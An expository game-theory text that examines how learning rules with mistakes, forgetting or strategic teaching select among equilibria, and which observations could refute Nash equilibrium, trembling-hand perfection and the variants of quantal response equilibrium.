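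Suppose 30 people play Game 2 in this way. A is the better action for a player if more than two thirds of the other players choose it. Without mistakes, if at most 9 people played B in the last round, everyone plays A in the next. If 10 or more played B, everyone is playing B within two rounds. In both cases, everyone then keeps playing the same action.

Mistakes can move the population from either equilibrium to the other. Moving from A to B takes 10 people slipping in the same round, and moving back takes 21. If each person slips 10% of the time, the move to B happens about once in 2,200 rounds and the move back about once in 170 trillion. The population therefore spends almost all its time at B, where each player earns 2 per game instead of 4. As the mistake rate ε shrinks, the ratio of time at A to time at B falls roughly in proportion to ε¹¹, so the share of time spent at A approaches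 zero.

In any symmetric two-by-two coordination game, this process selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, because more players have to err at once to upset it than to upset the other equilibrium. Peyton Young published a related model in the same year, summarised in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* (van Damme and Weibull, 2000). Each position in the game has its own population, and one member of each is drawn at random to play. Players look at a random sample of recent rounds and choose a best response to it, but occasionally make a mistake. Young calls an equilibrium stochastically stable if the share of time spent there doesn't vanish as mistakes become rare. In two-by-two games with a single risk-dominant equilibrium, only that equilibrium is stochastically stable.

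This rule responds to payoffs and still avoids a strict equilibrium, with two qualifications. The first is that the population visits (A, A) now and then, because mistakes can move play to any state, but the share of time it spends there goes to zero.

The second is that "in the long run" can mean a very long time. If the 30 people slip 1% of the time instead of 10%, a population that starts at A stays there for about four trillion rounds on average. Young's players can move sooner, because the number of mistakes needed depends on the size of their samples rather than the size of the population. If each player looks at ten past rounds, four mistakes can be enough to start a move from A to B, and seven to start a move back.

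### Mistakes that are rarer in some places

Bergin and Lipman objected that the mistake rate may depend on what the population is currently playing. Their example is the higher-payoff version of Game 2, where both players earn 8 at (A, A) and 6 at (B, B). In a large population, about 40% of the players have to make a mistake at once to move the population away from (A, A), and about 60% to move it away from (B, B). If the mistake rate is the same at both equilibria, the population therefore ends up at (B, B).

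Now suppose players slip with probability ε when the population is heading for (B, B), but only with probability ε^a when it is heading for (A, A). With N players, the chance of leaving each equilibrium is roughly

(ε^a)^(0.4N) for (A, A), and ε^(0.6N) for (B, B).

These are equal when a is 3/2. If a is larger, (A, A) is harder to leave, even though leaving it takes fewer mistakes, and the population spends almost all its time there.

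The same calculation for Game 2 gives a threshold of about 2, or 2.1 with 30 players. If the 30 players slip 10% of the time around (B, B) and 0.3% of the time around (A, A) (a = 2.5), they spend about 2,000 times as long at (A, A) as at (B, B).

Bergin and Lipman think rates like these are plausible if mistakes are really experiments. People at (A, A) already earn the highest payoff in the game, so they have little reason to try anything else. People at (B, B) might experiment in the hope of reaching (A, A).

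Their general theorem applies to any learning process with finitely many states, which covers any finite group of players with finite memories and finitely many actions. Mistakes can affect play in almost any way, provided that they can move play from any state to any other, their effect fades smoothly as they become rarer, and the chance of leaving a state depends only on the mistake rate in that state.

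Without mistakes, such a process may have many long-run patterns. In Game 2 the population could be at (A, A) forever, at (B, B) forever, or at each with some probability. Bergin and Lipman proved that for every such pattern, some set of mistake rates leads to it as the rates shrink to zero. Assuming that mistakes are rare therefore rules out none of these patterns unless we also restrict how the rates vary from state to state.

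Selten's trembling-hand perfection also lets us choose any pattern of mistakes whose probability shrinks to zero. It still excludes some equilibria, such as (B, L) in Game 1, because under every such pattern some player would do better by switching strategies. In the learning model, each strict equilibrium has some pattern of mistakes that supports it.

The selection reverses only if the mistake rates shrink at different speeds. If players at (A, A) always made mistakes a thousand times less often than players at (B, B), the population would still end up at (B, B) as both rates went to zero. But with 30 players at that ratio, (B, B) becomes more common than (A, A) only when the mistake rate at (B, B) is below about 0.2%. If players make mistakes 1% of the time at (B, B) and 0.001% of the time at (A, A), the population spends nearly all its time at (A, A).

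### Where do the mistakes come from?

Given the theorem, we need a theory of mistakes. Van Damme and Weibull assume that avoiding mistakes takes effort. Each player chooses an intended strategy and a probability ε of making a mistake. When a player makes a mistake, their action is drawn from a fixed distribution, such as one that makes every action equally likely. A lower ε takes more effort, and ε = 0 would take infinite effort.

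One of their effort costs is c(ε − ln ε), where c measures how much the player minds the effort. If a mistake loses the player an expected amount l, the best choice is

ε = c/(c + l).

In Game 2, a player who slips and then picks an action at random loses 0.5 on average at (A, A) and 1 at (B, B). With c = 0.01, players slip about 2% of the time at (A, A) and 1% of the time at (B, B). As c shrinks, both rates fall to zero, but the first remains about twice the second, so they shrink at the same speed and the Mailath, Kandori and Rob result still holds.

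In a symmetric two-by-two game, a lone deviator loses more at the risk-dominant equilibrium than at the other pure equilibrium. Players who care about losses are therefore more careful at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which makes it even harder to leave.

For games where the players' payoffs differ, van Damme and Weibull also require that different players have similar effort costs and that no player's mistake rate drops too abruptly as the loss rises. Without these conditions, the selection can fail. Suppose that only Column makes mistakes in the coordination game that pays (2, 1) at Row's favourite outcome, (1, 2) at Column's and nothing otherwise. The players leave Row's favourite only if two thirds of Row's sample consists of mistakes by Column, but one third is enough to make them leave Column's favourite, so they end up at Row's. The logit path has a similar bias, since it leads to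 the favourite of whichever player responds more precisely.

The second condition fails in a less natural case. Suppose a coordination game pays (5, 1) at one equilibrium, (2, 2) at the other and nothing otherwise. The first is risk-dominant, but Column loses only 1 by making a mistake there, while a player who makes any other mistake from either equilibrium loses at least 2. If mistakes that lose 1 are overwhelmingly more common than mistakes that lose 2, Column's mistakes move play away from the risk-dominant equilibrium. Van Damme and Weibull had to construct an unusual effort cost to produce this, and even then the risk-dominant equilibrium remains one of the possible limits.

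Their approach also applies to equilibria that aren't strict. In a version of Game 1 with doubled payoffs, they find that an equilibrium survives in which Row plays T three quarters of the time. Column makes mistakes so rarely that Row has almost nothing to gain by being careful, so Row never fully controls its actions.

In *Evolution with Mutations Driven by Control Costs* (2005), Kolstad argues that van Damme and Weibull's result comes from the assumption that players consider payoff losses when they decide how often to make mistakes, not from the cost of control.

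Bergin and Lipman assume that how often people experiment depends on how much they are earning, while van Damme and Weibull assume that how often people deviate depends on how much they would lose by it. Van Damme and Weibull's assumption seems right for slips, and Bergin and Lipman's makes sense for people who don't know what else they could earn. But Bergin and Lipman's is a weak reason to expect experiments at (B, B) in a large population that knows the game. One person among 30 who tries A earns 0 instead of 2 against each of the others, and needs 20 of them to try A in the same round for it to be worthwhile.

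Where the population ends up depends on the underlying learning rule as well as on the mistakes. Van Damme and Weibull point to a 1996 model by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo in which the population ends up at the equilibrium that is better for everyone, even when the other one is risk-dominant.

### Forgetting

Players can also lose a strict equilibrium because they forget. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, analyse experience-weighted attraction, a rule that Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho introduced in 1999. It includes fictitious play, replicator dynamics and simple reinforcement learning as special cases. In the version they treat most fully, each player keeps a score Q for every action and updates it after each round:

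Q(t) = (1 − α) Q(t − 1) + what the action earned or would have earned.

The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Here α is the share of the old score the player forgets each round, and β is how sensitive the player is to the scores.

As with players who discount old payoffs, players who forget can settle only at a logit QRE, here with λ = β/α. Pangallo and colleagues show that strict equilibria are stable if players forget nothing. If players forget at all, they can't settle exactly on any pair of pure strategies, and they can settle near a strict equilibrium only if a QRE is close to it.

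In a game that pays each player 4 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise, (A, A) and (B, B) are both strict equilibria. Under fictitious play or replicator dynamics, players who start close enough to (B, B) stay there. With β = 1, players who forget 20% of their scores each round also settle near (B, B) if they start close to it, and they play B about 99% of the time. If they forget 30%, there is no resting point near (B, B), and wherever they start, they end up playing A almost always.

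Forgetting removes the equilibrium that isn't risk-dominant, whether or not it is the inefficient one. In this game it is the inefficient one, because players who fail to coordinate get the same payoff whichever action they chose, so forgetting does help players escape an inefficient equilibrium, as Pangallo and colleagues say. In Game 2, forgetting removes the resting point near (A, A), the efficient equilibrium. That resting point exists only at high precision. Someone who designed a learning rule with forgetting to remove inefficient equilibria would therefore sometimes remove the efficient one.

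A different kind of inattention can keep players away from the only equilibrium of a game. Suppose players forget nothing, but when they update the score of an action they didn't take, they count only a fraction of what it would have earned. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, mutual cooperation pays 7 and a lone defector gets 12. If players count less than 7/12 of the payoff they missed, cooperating looks better to them than defecting, and players who start close to mutual cooperation stay there. Each earns 7 instead of the 4 they would get at the strict equilibrium of mutual defection.

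### A simulation of the dials

A commenter on LessWrong tried to find out whether simulated learners would reach the equilibrium in which a hundred prisoners keep their room at 99 degrees. Each simulated prisoner used one of four strategies, assigned at random to begin with:

- always choose 30
- always choose 100
- follow the 99-degree equilibrium rule
- choose a random number from 30 to 100

In each round, a prisoner kept the same strategy with probability 7/8 and otherwise picked again, with a better chance of picking strategies that had earned higher rewards. In all ten runs, everyone was choosing 30 within 10,000 rounds.

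This is some evidence that learners who start with a mixture of strategies won't learn to choose 99 degrees. But we should expect that, because the threat of punishment deters nobody once some prisoners always choose 30.

A harder test is whether prisoners who all start at the 99-degree equilibrium would leave it. Another commenter asked this, and the author explained how to change the program to try it, but gave no result. The equilibrium would probably collapse. We saw that it fails when each prisoner slips in more than about 0.36% of rounds. Each prisoner reconsiders in one round out of eight, so the threat could hold only if those who reconsider pick a different strategy less than about 3% of the time. The true limit is even lower, because a prisoner who switches keeps the new strategy for eight rounds on average.

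Such a collapse would come from the frequent switching, and a rule with rarer switching might preserve the equilibrium for a long time. We can't tell how much the frequency of switching matters from ten runs of one program with four strategies. The simulated prisoners also can't invent strategies, so none of them could have tried the milder punishments that make an equilibrium more robust.

### What if the others hold to the equilibrium?

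Most of the rules in this section avoid a strict equilibrium when everybody uses them, but one person using such a rule may not avoid it.

Suppose the other players stick to their part of a strict equilibrium, and a player who deviates alone loses at least g per round. If this player deviates in a fraction f of rounds, the average loss, which is also the regret per round, is at least f × g. A player who wants to lose almost nothing must therefore play the equilibrium action in almost every round, and so must any no-regret rule.

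When everyone in a population best-responds with rare mistakes, the population ends up at (B, B) in Game 2. But a single learner who follows this rule among 29 people who always play A will also play A, except by mistake, because A is always the best response to the last round. The rule avoids (A, A) only because other people make mistakes too.

We can design a rule that avoids the other equilibrium instead. Under this rule, a player of Game 2 repeats A after earning 4, and otherwise chooses between A and B at random. When two people use it, they have a one in four chance of playing (A, A) in each round until they first do, which takes about four rounds on average. They then play (A, A) forever, so they never settle at (B, B). But someone who uses the rule against an opponent who always plays B never earns 4 and keeps choosing at random.

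| Rule in Game 2 | If everyone uses it | If the others hold to the equilibrium it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with rare mistakes | Nearly always (B, B), earning 2 | Joins them at (A, A), earning almost 4 |
| Always B | (B, B), earning 2 | Earns 3 instead of 4 |
| Repeat A after earning 4, otherwise choose at random | (A, A), earning 4 | Earns 1 instead of 2 |

A player using the third rule loses 1 per round on average for as long as the opponent plays B, because the player chooses A half the time and loses 2 each time. Whether the rule is a good one depends on which other players use it.

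Refusing to play an equilibrium can leave a player only slightly worse off. In the dial game, a lone prisoner who always chooses 30 makes the room only 0.3 degrees hotter, and if a second prisoner does the same, both are better off for refusing. Refusal is harder to make worthwhile in Game 2 when the population is large, because one more person playing A barely changes what the others should do.

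Refusing to play an equilibrium can also benefit a player if the others eventually adapt. In the coordination game with payoffs (3, 1) at Row's favourite outcome and (1, 3) at Column's, suppose the players have spent 100 rounds at Column's favourite, which is a strict equilibrium, and Column uses fictitious play. Row starts playing for the other outcome and earns 0 instead of 1 per round. Column switches once Row's new action makes up more than three quarters of Row's past play, which takes about 300 rounds. Row then earns 3 per round instead of 1, recovers the loss in another 150 rounds, and is ahead from then on.

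### Would players choose such a rule for themselves?

Schipper (2021), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, asks which learning rules players would keep if they knew what rule the other player was using. Here is one of his examples, with the actions relabelled:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **Down** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Up is strictly dominant for Row, and the only equilibrium is (Up, Right), which is strict and gives both players 13. If Row earned 17 and 14 from Down instead of 15 and 9, with everything else the same, Down would be strictly dominant and the only equilibrium would be (Down, Left).

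Column has the same payoffs in both games, so under an uncoupled rule Column can tell them apart only by how Row behaves. Suppose Column's rule, when both players use it, leads to equilibrium in every game that has one in pure strategies. Row can then play the first game exactly as the rule would have Row play the second. Column responds as it would in the second game and settles on Left while Row plays Down. Row earns 15 per round instead of 13, and Column earns 7 instead of 13.

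Row has therefore designed a rule under which the game's only equilibrium never arises, and profits from it. This is consistent with the loss calculated above. If Column had kept playing Right, Row would have earned 9 by playing Down and lost 4 in every round. Row gains because Column's rule makes Column respond to what Row does.

Schipper treats the choice of learning rule as a game. A player's payoff in this game is the long-run average payoff its rule earns, averaged over all games of a given size. He proves that no uncoupled rule that leads to Nash equilibrium in every finite game is an equilibrium of this larger game. A player facing such a rule can do better by acting as if it had different payoffs, which Schipper calls strategic teaching. On average over two-player games with a pure equilibrium, the teacher can earn at least as much as a player who commits to an action first and lets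 the other respond, which is more than it would earn by learning based on its true payoffs.

The result holds even for two-by-two games alone, and also for rules that lead only to correlated equilibrium. A similar incentive appears when the equilibrium is mixed. In Matching Pennies with a payoff of 2 for Row when both show heads, Row's equilibrium payoff is 0.2. If Row hides the extra payoff by behaving as in the ordinary game, Column continues to show heads half the time, and Row earns 0.25.

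Schipper shows that an uncoupled teacher, who doesn't know the other player's payoffs, can still discover enough to teach, provided the learner's rule depends only on a fixed number of recent rounds. The teacher pretends to have each relevant kind of payoff in turn, for long enough to see how the learner responds, and then adopts the most profitable pretence. This works because the teacher remembers more than the learner does.

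Someone who meets a different stranger in each round has less reason to teach, since they will rarely face the person they taught in the next round. But Schipper notes that a large population doesn't always remove the incentive. Glenn Ellison showed in 1997 that a single rational player among people who use fictitious play can steer a two-by-two coordination game to its risk-dominant equilibrium.

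There are exceptions in games where players have no reason to mislead each other. In a common-interest game, one pair of payoffs is better for both players than any other. Schipper proves that in these games, some uncoupled rule leads to the best equilibrium and players would keep that rule if the others used it. Game 2 is an example. If both players repeat A after earning 4 and otherwise choose at random, they soon earn 4 in every round. Neither can gain by changing rules, because 4 is the highest payoff in the game.

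So it is possible to design a rule that never settles at (B, B), a strict and risk-dominant equilibrium, and that its users have no reason to abandon. But the rule relies on both players knowing that their interests agree. Schipper proves that the exception fails once any payoffs for one player can be paired with any payoffs for the other, because a player can no longer infer the other's preferences from their own. Someone with Game 2's payoffs might then face an opponent for whom B is strictly dominant, and would keep choosing at random while the opponent played B.

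## What observations would refute each concept?

Learning rules like these can keep players away from an equilibrium. Whether that counts against the equilibrium depends on which observations could refute it. The empirical content of a theory is the set of possible observations that it forbids. A theory that forbids nothing may seem to fit the data well, but no data could refute it.

*The paradox of monotone structural QRE* (Velez and Brown, 2019) treats a theory as a collection of assumptions about things we can't observe, such as players' errors, together with the behaviour that each assumption allows. The theory is falsifiable if there is some behaviour that none of the assumptions allows.

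### Nash equilibrium, with and without known payoffs

If we know the payoffs in Game 1 and see Column play R once, we know that the players weren't in a Nash equilibrium, because Column never plays R in any Nash equilibrium of that game. Seeing Row play T or B can't refute Nash equilibrium. In Game 2, no single outcome can refute it, because all four outcomes have positive probability in the mixed equilibrium.

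We learn more if many pairs of strangers each play once. In the asymmetric matching pennies game where Row earns 4 at Up and Left, Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Left 20% of the time in Nash equilibrium. If the Rows were playing this equilibrium, the chance that at least 70 out of 100 would play Up is about 1 in 25,000, so that result would be strong evidence against it.

The test is weaker when a game has several equilibria. If all pairs in Game 2 play the same equilibrium, they play A always, never, or two thirds of the time. But different pairs might play different equilibria, and a blend of the three could give any overall frequency of A. Even then, only the mixed equilibrium produces coordination failures, so at most 4/9 of pairs should fail to coordinate, and (A, B) should be as common as (B, A).

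We also rarely know the payoffs exactly, because an experimenter knows how much money the players can win but not how much they value it. Suppose the payoffs in matching pennies are dollars, and Row values $4 only twice as much as $1. Column must then play Left a third of the time, instead of a fifth, to keep Row indifferent. If we know only that Row prefers more money to less, any frequency of Left below one half is compatible with equilibrium. Row must still play Up exactly half the time, because Column's only possible prizes are $0 and $1.

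If we know nothing about preferences, any single outcome could be an equilibrium, since it might be everyone's favourite. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) shows how to test equilibrium by watching what the same players do when different actions are available. The paper studies a weaker concept, in which each player picks one of their k best replies, and Nash equilibrium in pure strategies is the case k = 1. For example, suppose players who are never indifferent choose (T, L) from a two-by-two game, then choose (B, L) after we remove R. No preferences can make both outcomes Nash equilibria, because the first requires Row to prefer T to B against L, and the second requires the opposite.

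Repetition makes Nash equilibrium much harder to refute. By the folk theorem, patient players can sustain a wide range of average payoffs in equilibrium. If the players might be patient enough and there is no known last round, no finite record of a repeated prisoner's dilemma can refute Nash equilibrium. Whatever the players have done so far could be part of a plan that ends in permanent cooperation, with any deviation punished by permanent defection.

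### What perfection adds

Perfect equilibrium rules out everything that Nash equilibrium rules out, and weakly dominated strategies as well. For someone who can see only what firms do in the market game, a price war after entry refutes both concepts, because it never happens in a Nash equilibrium. An entrant that stays out refutes only perfect equilibrium, in which the entrant comes in because the incumbent would accommodate it.

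Trembling-hand perfection rules out B in Game 1, so taken literally, a single B refutes it. But the reason to avoid B is that people sometimes make mistakes, and someone who makes mistakes will sometimes play B. If Row plays B in 3% of rounds, we can say that Row's hand trembles 3% of the time, and likewise for 1% or 10%. The definition makes trembles vanish in the limit but doesn't specify how common they are in an actual game, so any small positive frequency of B is consistent with perfection.

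To refute this version, we need a theory of mistakes. If every wrong action were equally likely, for instance, seeing Column play R 1% of the time and Row play B 10% of the time would refute it. But a more plausible theory may not rule out the dominated action. When van Damme and Weibull let players choose how carefully to avoid mistakes, an equilibrium survived in which Row plays the dominated action a quarter of the time.

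The ban also depends on an exact tie, so it disappears if Row even slightly prefers B to T when Column plays L. This matters less in the market game, where the order of moves creates the tie.

### How QRE can fit anything

QRE builds mistakes into its predictions, so a few bad choices don't refute it. Haile and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about errors, no behaviour in a single game can refute it. For any game with finitely many players and actions, and any behaviour in which each player uses every action at least occasionally, some payoff errors averaging zero make that behaviour a structural QRE. This remains true if the errors on a player's different actions must be independent, or if they must have the same distribution. Requiring both does restrict behaviour.

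Let's try to explain an absurd pattern of play in Game 1. Column plays R 90% of the time, even though R is strictly dominated, and Row plays B 90% of the time, even though B is a very bad reply to R.

Column's expected payoff is 1 from L and 0 from R. Row's is 1 from T and, because Column plays L only 10% of the time, 0.1 from B. Both players nearly always choose the worse action, which lowers Column's expected payoff by 1 and Row's by 0.9.

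Next we choose errors that reverse the ranking 90% of the time. Smith (2025) does this in *To QRE or not to QRE?* by giving only the worse action an error, as in our earlier example of structural QRE. Let this error be +1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1, so it averages zero. Column then sees R as worth 1.5 nine times in ten and picks it over L. Otherwise R looks worth −13.5, and Column picks L. With the same errors, Row sees B as worth 1.6 nine times in ten and −13.4 otherwise, so Row plays B 90% of the time.

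This is a QRE. Each player correctly expects the other's behaviour and always picks the action that looks best. Requiring correct expectations didn't help refute QRE, because we started with the behaviour and derived the correct expectations from it. More rounds of Game 1 wouldn't help either, since the construction matches the true frequencies, not just a sample of them.

These errors have different distributions, because one action has no error. Identical distributions can give the same result if the errors are correlated. Let the error on L be uniform between −6 and 6. The error on R is 1.2 higher, unless that would take it above 6, in which case it is 10.8 lower. Each error is then uniform between −6 and 6, but R's is higher 90% of the time, by enough to make Column choose R. The same errors on T and B work for Row.

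People are unlikely to make errors like these. Haile and colleagues argue that a good fit in one game is not evidence for QRE unless we specify which errors are allowed. They don't present the theorem as an objection to QRE.

### Assumptions that restore content

One way to make quantal response equilibrium testable again is to assume that a player's errors are exchangeable across actions, meaning that swapping them doesn't change their joint distribution. With two actions, each error is then the larger one half the time. An action with a lower payoff can look better only when its error is larger, so players choose it at most half the time. This rules out both constructions above.

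Quantal response equilibrium can also be refuted if we assume that the errors have the same distribution in different games, which Haile and colleagues call invariance. This assumption allows absurd behaviour in one game but restricts how behaviour changes between games. Suppose we raise Column's payoff for playing R in Game 1 from 0 to 0.5. R is now only 0.5 worse than L, so with the same errors Column must play R at least as often as before. If Column plays R 90% of the time before the change and 60% after it, no single distribution of errors explains both games.

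With more actions, we can rank them by how much their expected payoffs rise between the two games. For any k, the total probability of the top k actions can't fall.

We can also test by removing actions. Suppose a player chooses action 3 over action 1 70% of the time, and over action 2 80% of the time, when only the two actions being compared are available. Action 3 must then beat both at once at least 50% of the time, so the player must choose it at least that often when all three are available. This test works only if the other players' behaviour doesn't change when we remove an action. That is true, for example, when the player moves first and the other player sees the move before responding.

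If people make bigger errors about bigger sums, invariance is false, and a failed test may not refute quantal response equilibrium. For such cases, Haile and colleagues suggest the weaker assumption that a player's errors don't depend on the other players' payoffs. We can then test the concept by changing Column's payoffs and watching how Row reacts.

Most applications use logit errors, which are independent and identically distributed, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A logit QRE in which both players have the same λ can restrict behaviour a great deal. In Game 1, for example, Row can't play T more than 57% of the time. The restriction is weaker in Game 2, where the logit formula can produce any frequency of A up to one half, and any above two thirds, if we are free to choose λ. Researchers often estimate a new λ for each version of a game, which removes the restrictions that a fixed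 λ would impose across games.

### Better actions more often

Goeree and colleagues responded to an early draft of the theorem with regular QRE, which requires players to choose better actions more often than worse ones. We can check this in a single game without knowing anything about errors. In Game 1, regular QRE requires Row to play T, and Column to play L, more than half the time.

Regular QRE requires each player to choose the better action more often. In asymmetric matching pennies, Up is better for Row if Column plays Left more than 20% of the time, and Left is better for Column if Row plays Up less than half the time. Row must therefore play Up more than half the time, and Column must play Left between 20% and 50% of the time. This region covers 15% of the square of possible frequency pairs. In ordinary matching pennies, regular QRE allows only the Nash equilibrium, in which both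 players choose each action half the time.

Friedman and Mauersberger narrow the prediction by assuming that all players respond to payoff differences in the same way. In the asymmetric game, this reduces the allowed area from 15% to about 8%.

### Testing for any fixed distribution of errors

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, test structural QRE with no assumption about the shape of the errors, only that their distribution is the same across several games. Let u be the list of a player's expected payoffs, and let

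V(u) = E[maxⱼ (uⱼ + εⱼ)]

be the average payoff, errors included, of a player who always picks the action that looks best. If uⱼ rises slightly, the player gains only when choosing action j. So V rises with uⱼ at a rate equal to Pⱼ, the probability of choosing j. V is also convex, so it never falls below its tangents:

V(u′) ≥ V(u) + Σⱼ Pⱼ (u′ⱼ − uⱼ).

Now take a series of games that ends where it started, write down this inequality for each step, and add them up. The V terms cancel, leaving

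Σₘ Σⱼ (uⱼᵐ⁺¹ − uⱼᵐ) Pⱼᵐ ≤ 0,

where m numbers the games. This condition is called cyclic monotonicity. We can calculate everything in it from the payoffs and the observed frequencies. For two games, it becomes

Σⱼ (u′ⱼ − uⱼ)(P′ⱼ − Pⱼ) ≥ 0.

On balance, players must shift towards the actions whose expected payoffs have risen most. With two actions, this means that players choose an action at least as often as before when its advantage over the other grows.

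Melo and colleagues had 96 students play four card-matching games, each with three cards, which differed only in Row's payoffs. In one game, Row earned 20 instead of 10 when both players chose card 1. Rows chose card 1 more often, 47% of the time instead of 27%. But Columns chose card 1 nearly half the time, which made card 2 Row's best choice. Card 2's expected payoff rose about twice as much as card 1's, yet Rows chose card 2 22% of the time instead of 35%. The two-game sum for these averages is about −0.09, which violates the condition.

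In the pooled data, the test clearly rejected QRE, with a statistic of 68 against a critical value of 30. All the violations came from the row players. But the pooled test assumes that everyone draws errors from the same distribution, which may not be true. When Melo and colleagues tested each student separately, they rejected QRE for 29 of the 96 at the 5% level. The other 67 results support QRE less strongly than they might seem to, because each student played each game for only 10 or 20 rounds. The individual test also checks only whether each student responded sensibly to a given pattern of opposing play, not whether the players were in equilibrium.

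The test also assumes that we know the players' utilities and that the data come from only one equilibrium. Allowing for risk aversion didn't change the results much.

### The paradox of monotone structural QRE

It would be natural to combine the two approaches by keeping structural QRE but allowing only errors that make players choose better actions more often. Velez and Brown showed that this forbids too much. Their example extends Game 1 to three actions for Row:

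| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 5, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **b** | 5, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 1 | 4, 0 |

L is Column's better action, and if Column occasionally plays R, then c is better for Row than b, and b is better than a. Suppose Column plays L 99% of the time, and Row plays a 3% of the time, b 35% and c 62%. Both players choose better actions more often, so this is a regular QRE.

Logit errors can't produce Row's observed play. The payoff gap between b and c is twice the gap between a and b, so under the logit formula the ratio of c's frequency to b's must be the square of the ratio of b's frequency to a's. Row plays b about 12 times as often as a, so Row would have to play c about 136 times as often as b. The formula also implies that Row can never play b more than a third of the time.

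The same limit holds for all exchangeable errors. Take any three error values, say 0, x and y, with 0 < x < y. There are six equally likely ways to assign them to the three actions. Action b can be chosen only if its error is larger than c's, which happens in three of the six. In one of those three, b has y and c has x, so b is chosen only if y − x is more than the gap between b and c. In another, a has y and b has x, so b is chosen only if y − x is less than the gap between a and b. The first gap is larger than the second, so b can't be chosen in both cases, and is therefore chosen in at most two of the six assignments, or a third of the time.

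Velez and Brown prove that the limit holds for any errors that always make players choose better actions more often than worse ones. A similar game exists whenever at least one player has three or more actions. Structural QRE therefore either allows behaviour in which players favour worse actions, or forbids some behaviour in which they favour better ones. If an experiment rejected structural QRE in such a game, players could still be responding sensibly to payoffs, and only the assumption that errors are added to payoffs could be wrong. Regular QRE doesn't have this problem.

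### Empirical equilibrium

Regular QRE allows a wide range of behaviour, including play that is close to random. Velez and Brown's empirical equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium that regular QREs can approach, allows much less because it also requires play to be close to a Nash equilibrium. To refute it, we would need to see play settle close to a Nash equilibrium that regular QREs cannot approach, such as (B, L) in Game 1.

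In almost all games, empirical equilibrium excludes no Nash equilibria, for the same reason that perfection excludes none. Velez and Brown reply that the games people play aren't random. Auctions and other designed institutions often give players exact payoff ties, because their rules are meant to create particular incentives.

Empirical equilibrium doesn't always exclude weakly dominated strategies, and Velez and Brown argue that it shouldn't. In one of their games, two partners called Underdog and Top Dog bid for a pie worth 40. The higher bidder takes the pie and pays their bid to the other, and Top Dog wins ties. The pie shrinks to 20 if Underdog gets it. The payoffs, with Underdog's first, are:

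| Underdog's bid | Top Dog bids 10 | Top Dog bids 15 | Top Dog bids 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 10, 30 | 15, 25 | 20, 20 |
| **15** | 5, 15 | 15, 25 | 20, 20 |
| **20** | 0, 20 | 0, 20 | 20, 20 |

Bidding 10 weakly dominates Underdog's other bids. If Underdog always bids 10, so does Top Dog, and Underdog gets 10. But if Underdog bids 15 at least a third of the time, Top Dog does better to bid 15, and Underdog gets 15. The dominated bid keeps Top Dog from bidding low, and Underdog loses nothing by making it as long as Top Dog bids 15.

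Perfect equilibrium allows only the split of 10 and 30. Empirical equilibrium also allows 15 and 25, with Underdog bidding 15 between a third and half the time. It rules out an equal split, which is a Nash equilibrium outcome but would require Underdog to always bid 20.

Requiring players to choose better actions at least as often as worse ones may be too strict, since it forces them to choose equally good actions equally often. Velez and Brown therefore offer a version in which players must choose a better action at least m times as often as a worse one, for some m between 0 and 1. The smaller m is, the less behavior this version rules out. In Game 1, Row must play T at least m/(1 + m) of the time, which is half if m = 1 and a third if m = 1/2. As m approaches zero, this minimum also approaches zero, its value in Nash equilibrium.

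### Beliefs as evidence

Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed a looser alternative in *M Equilibrium* (2018, published 2021). As in regular QRE, players choose better actions more often, but their beliefs can be wrong as long as they lead players to rank their actions correctly. The prediction is therefore a set of choices paired with a set of beliefs, without any formula for the errors.

In asymmetric matching pennies, suppose Column plays Left 25% of the time, but Row thinks the frequency is 45%. Up is better than Down at either frequency, so Row's mistake is consistent with M equilibrium but not with any version of QRE. If Row usually plays Up but thinks Column plays Left only 10% of the time, M equilibrium fails too. Experimenters who ask players about their beliefs can therefore test M equilibrium in ways that choices alone don't allow.

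Its predictions about choices are very weak because they include every regular QRE. *S Equilibrium* (2023) objects that the predicted sets can be unrealistically large even in simple games.

The trade-off also appears in models with other unobserved components. In *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025), players are uncertain about the distribution of the errors in their payoffs and act on the most favourable one they consider possible. If we can freely choose which distributions each player considers possible, the model fits any behaviour in which every action has positive probability. It becomes falsifiable if we fix the distribution of each error and leave only the dependence between errors open.

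This table shows what each concept allows when we know the payoffs and everyone plays the same equilibrium:

| Concept | Game 1 | Asymmetric matching pennies | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | L always, T at any rate | Up 50%, Left 20% | Both play A always, never or 2/3 of the time |
| Perfect | T and L always | Same as Nash | Same as Nash |
| Empirical equilibrium | L always, T at least half the time | Same as Nash | Same as Nash |
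| Logit QRE, one unknown λ for both | A curve, with T never above 57% | A curve from both at 50% to the Nash point | Both play A equally often, either up to half the time or more than 2/3 |
| Regular QRE | T and L each more than half the time | Up more than half, Left 20% to 50% | Both play A less than half the time, or both more than 2/3 |
| Structural QRE, any errors | Anything, if players use every action | The same | The same |

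### What a learning rule adds

None of these concepts describes how players reach an equilibrium, and Velez and Brown explicitly leave that process out of their model. A learning rule with a given starting point predicts a whole path of play, so we can test it on behavior for which the static concepts make no prediction.

In Game 1, for example, replicator dynamics, smoothed best response and fictitious play all lead close to a Nash equilibrium. But Row's frequency of T takes a different path under each, so we could tell the three rules apart from a single run.

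We can also separate learning rules by choosing where play starts. If 70% of a population starts by playing A in Game 2, replicator dynamics lead to (A, A), but smoothed best response with λ = 5 leads close to (B, B). No static test could separate these two rules, because both outcomes are compatible with Nash equilibrium. In Shapley's game, the static concepts all allow players to choose each action a third of the time, but fictitious play predicts longer and longer runs of the same choice. Seeing such runs would count against every static concept, and not seeing them would count against fictitious play.

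We can test all uncoupled rules at once. Under an uncoupled rule, two players with the same payoffs and the same experience of play choose their next action with the same probabilities, even if their opponents' payoffs differ. If their probabilities differ, and not because of differences between the two people, no uncoupled rule describes them.

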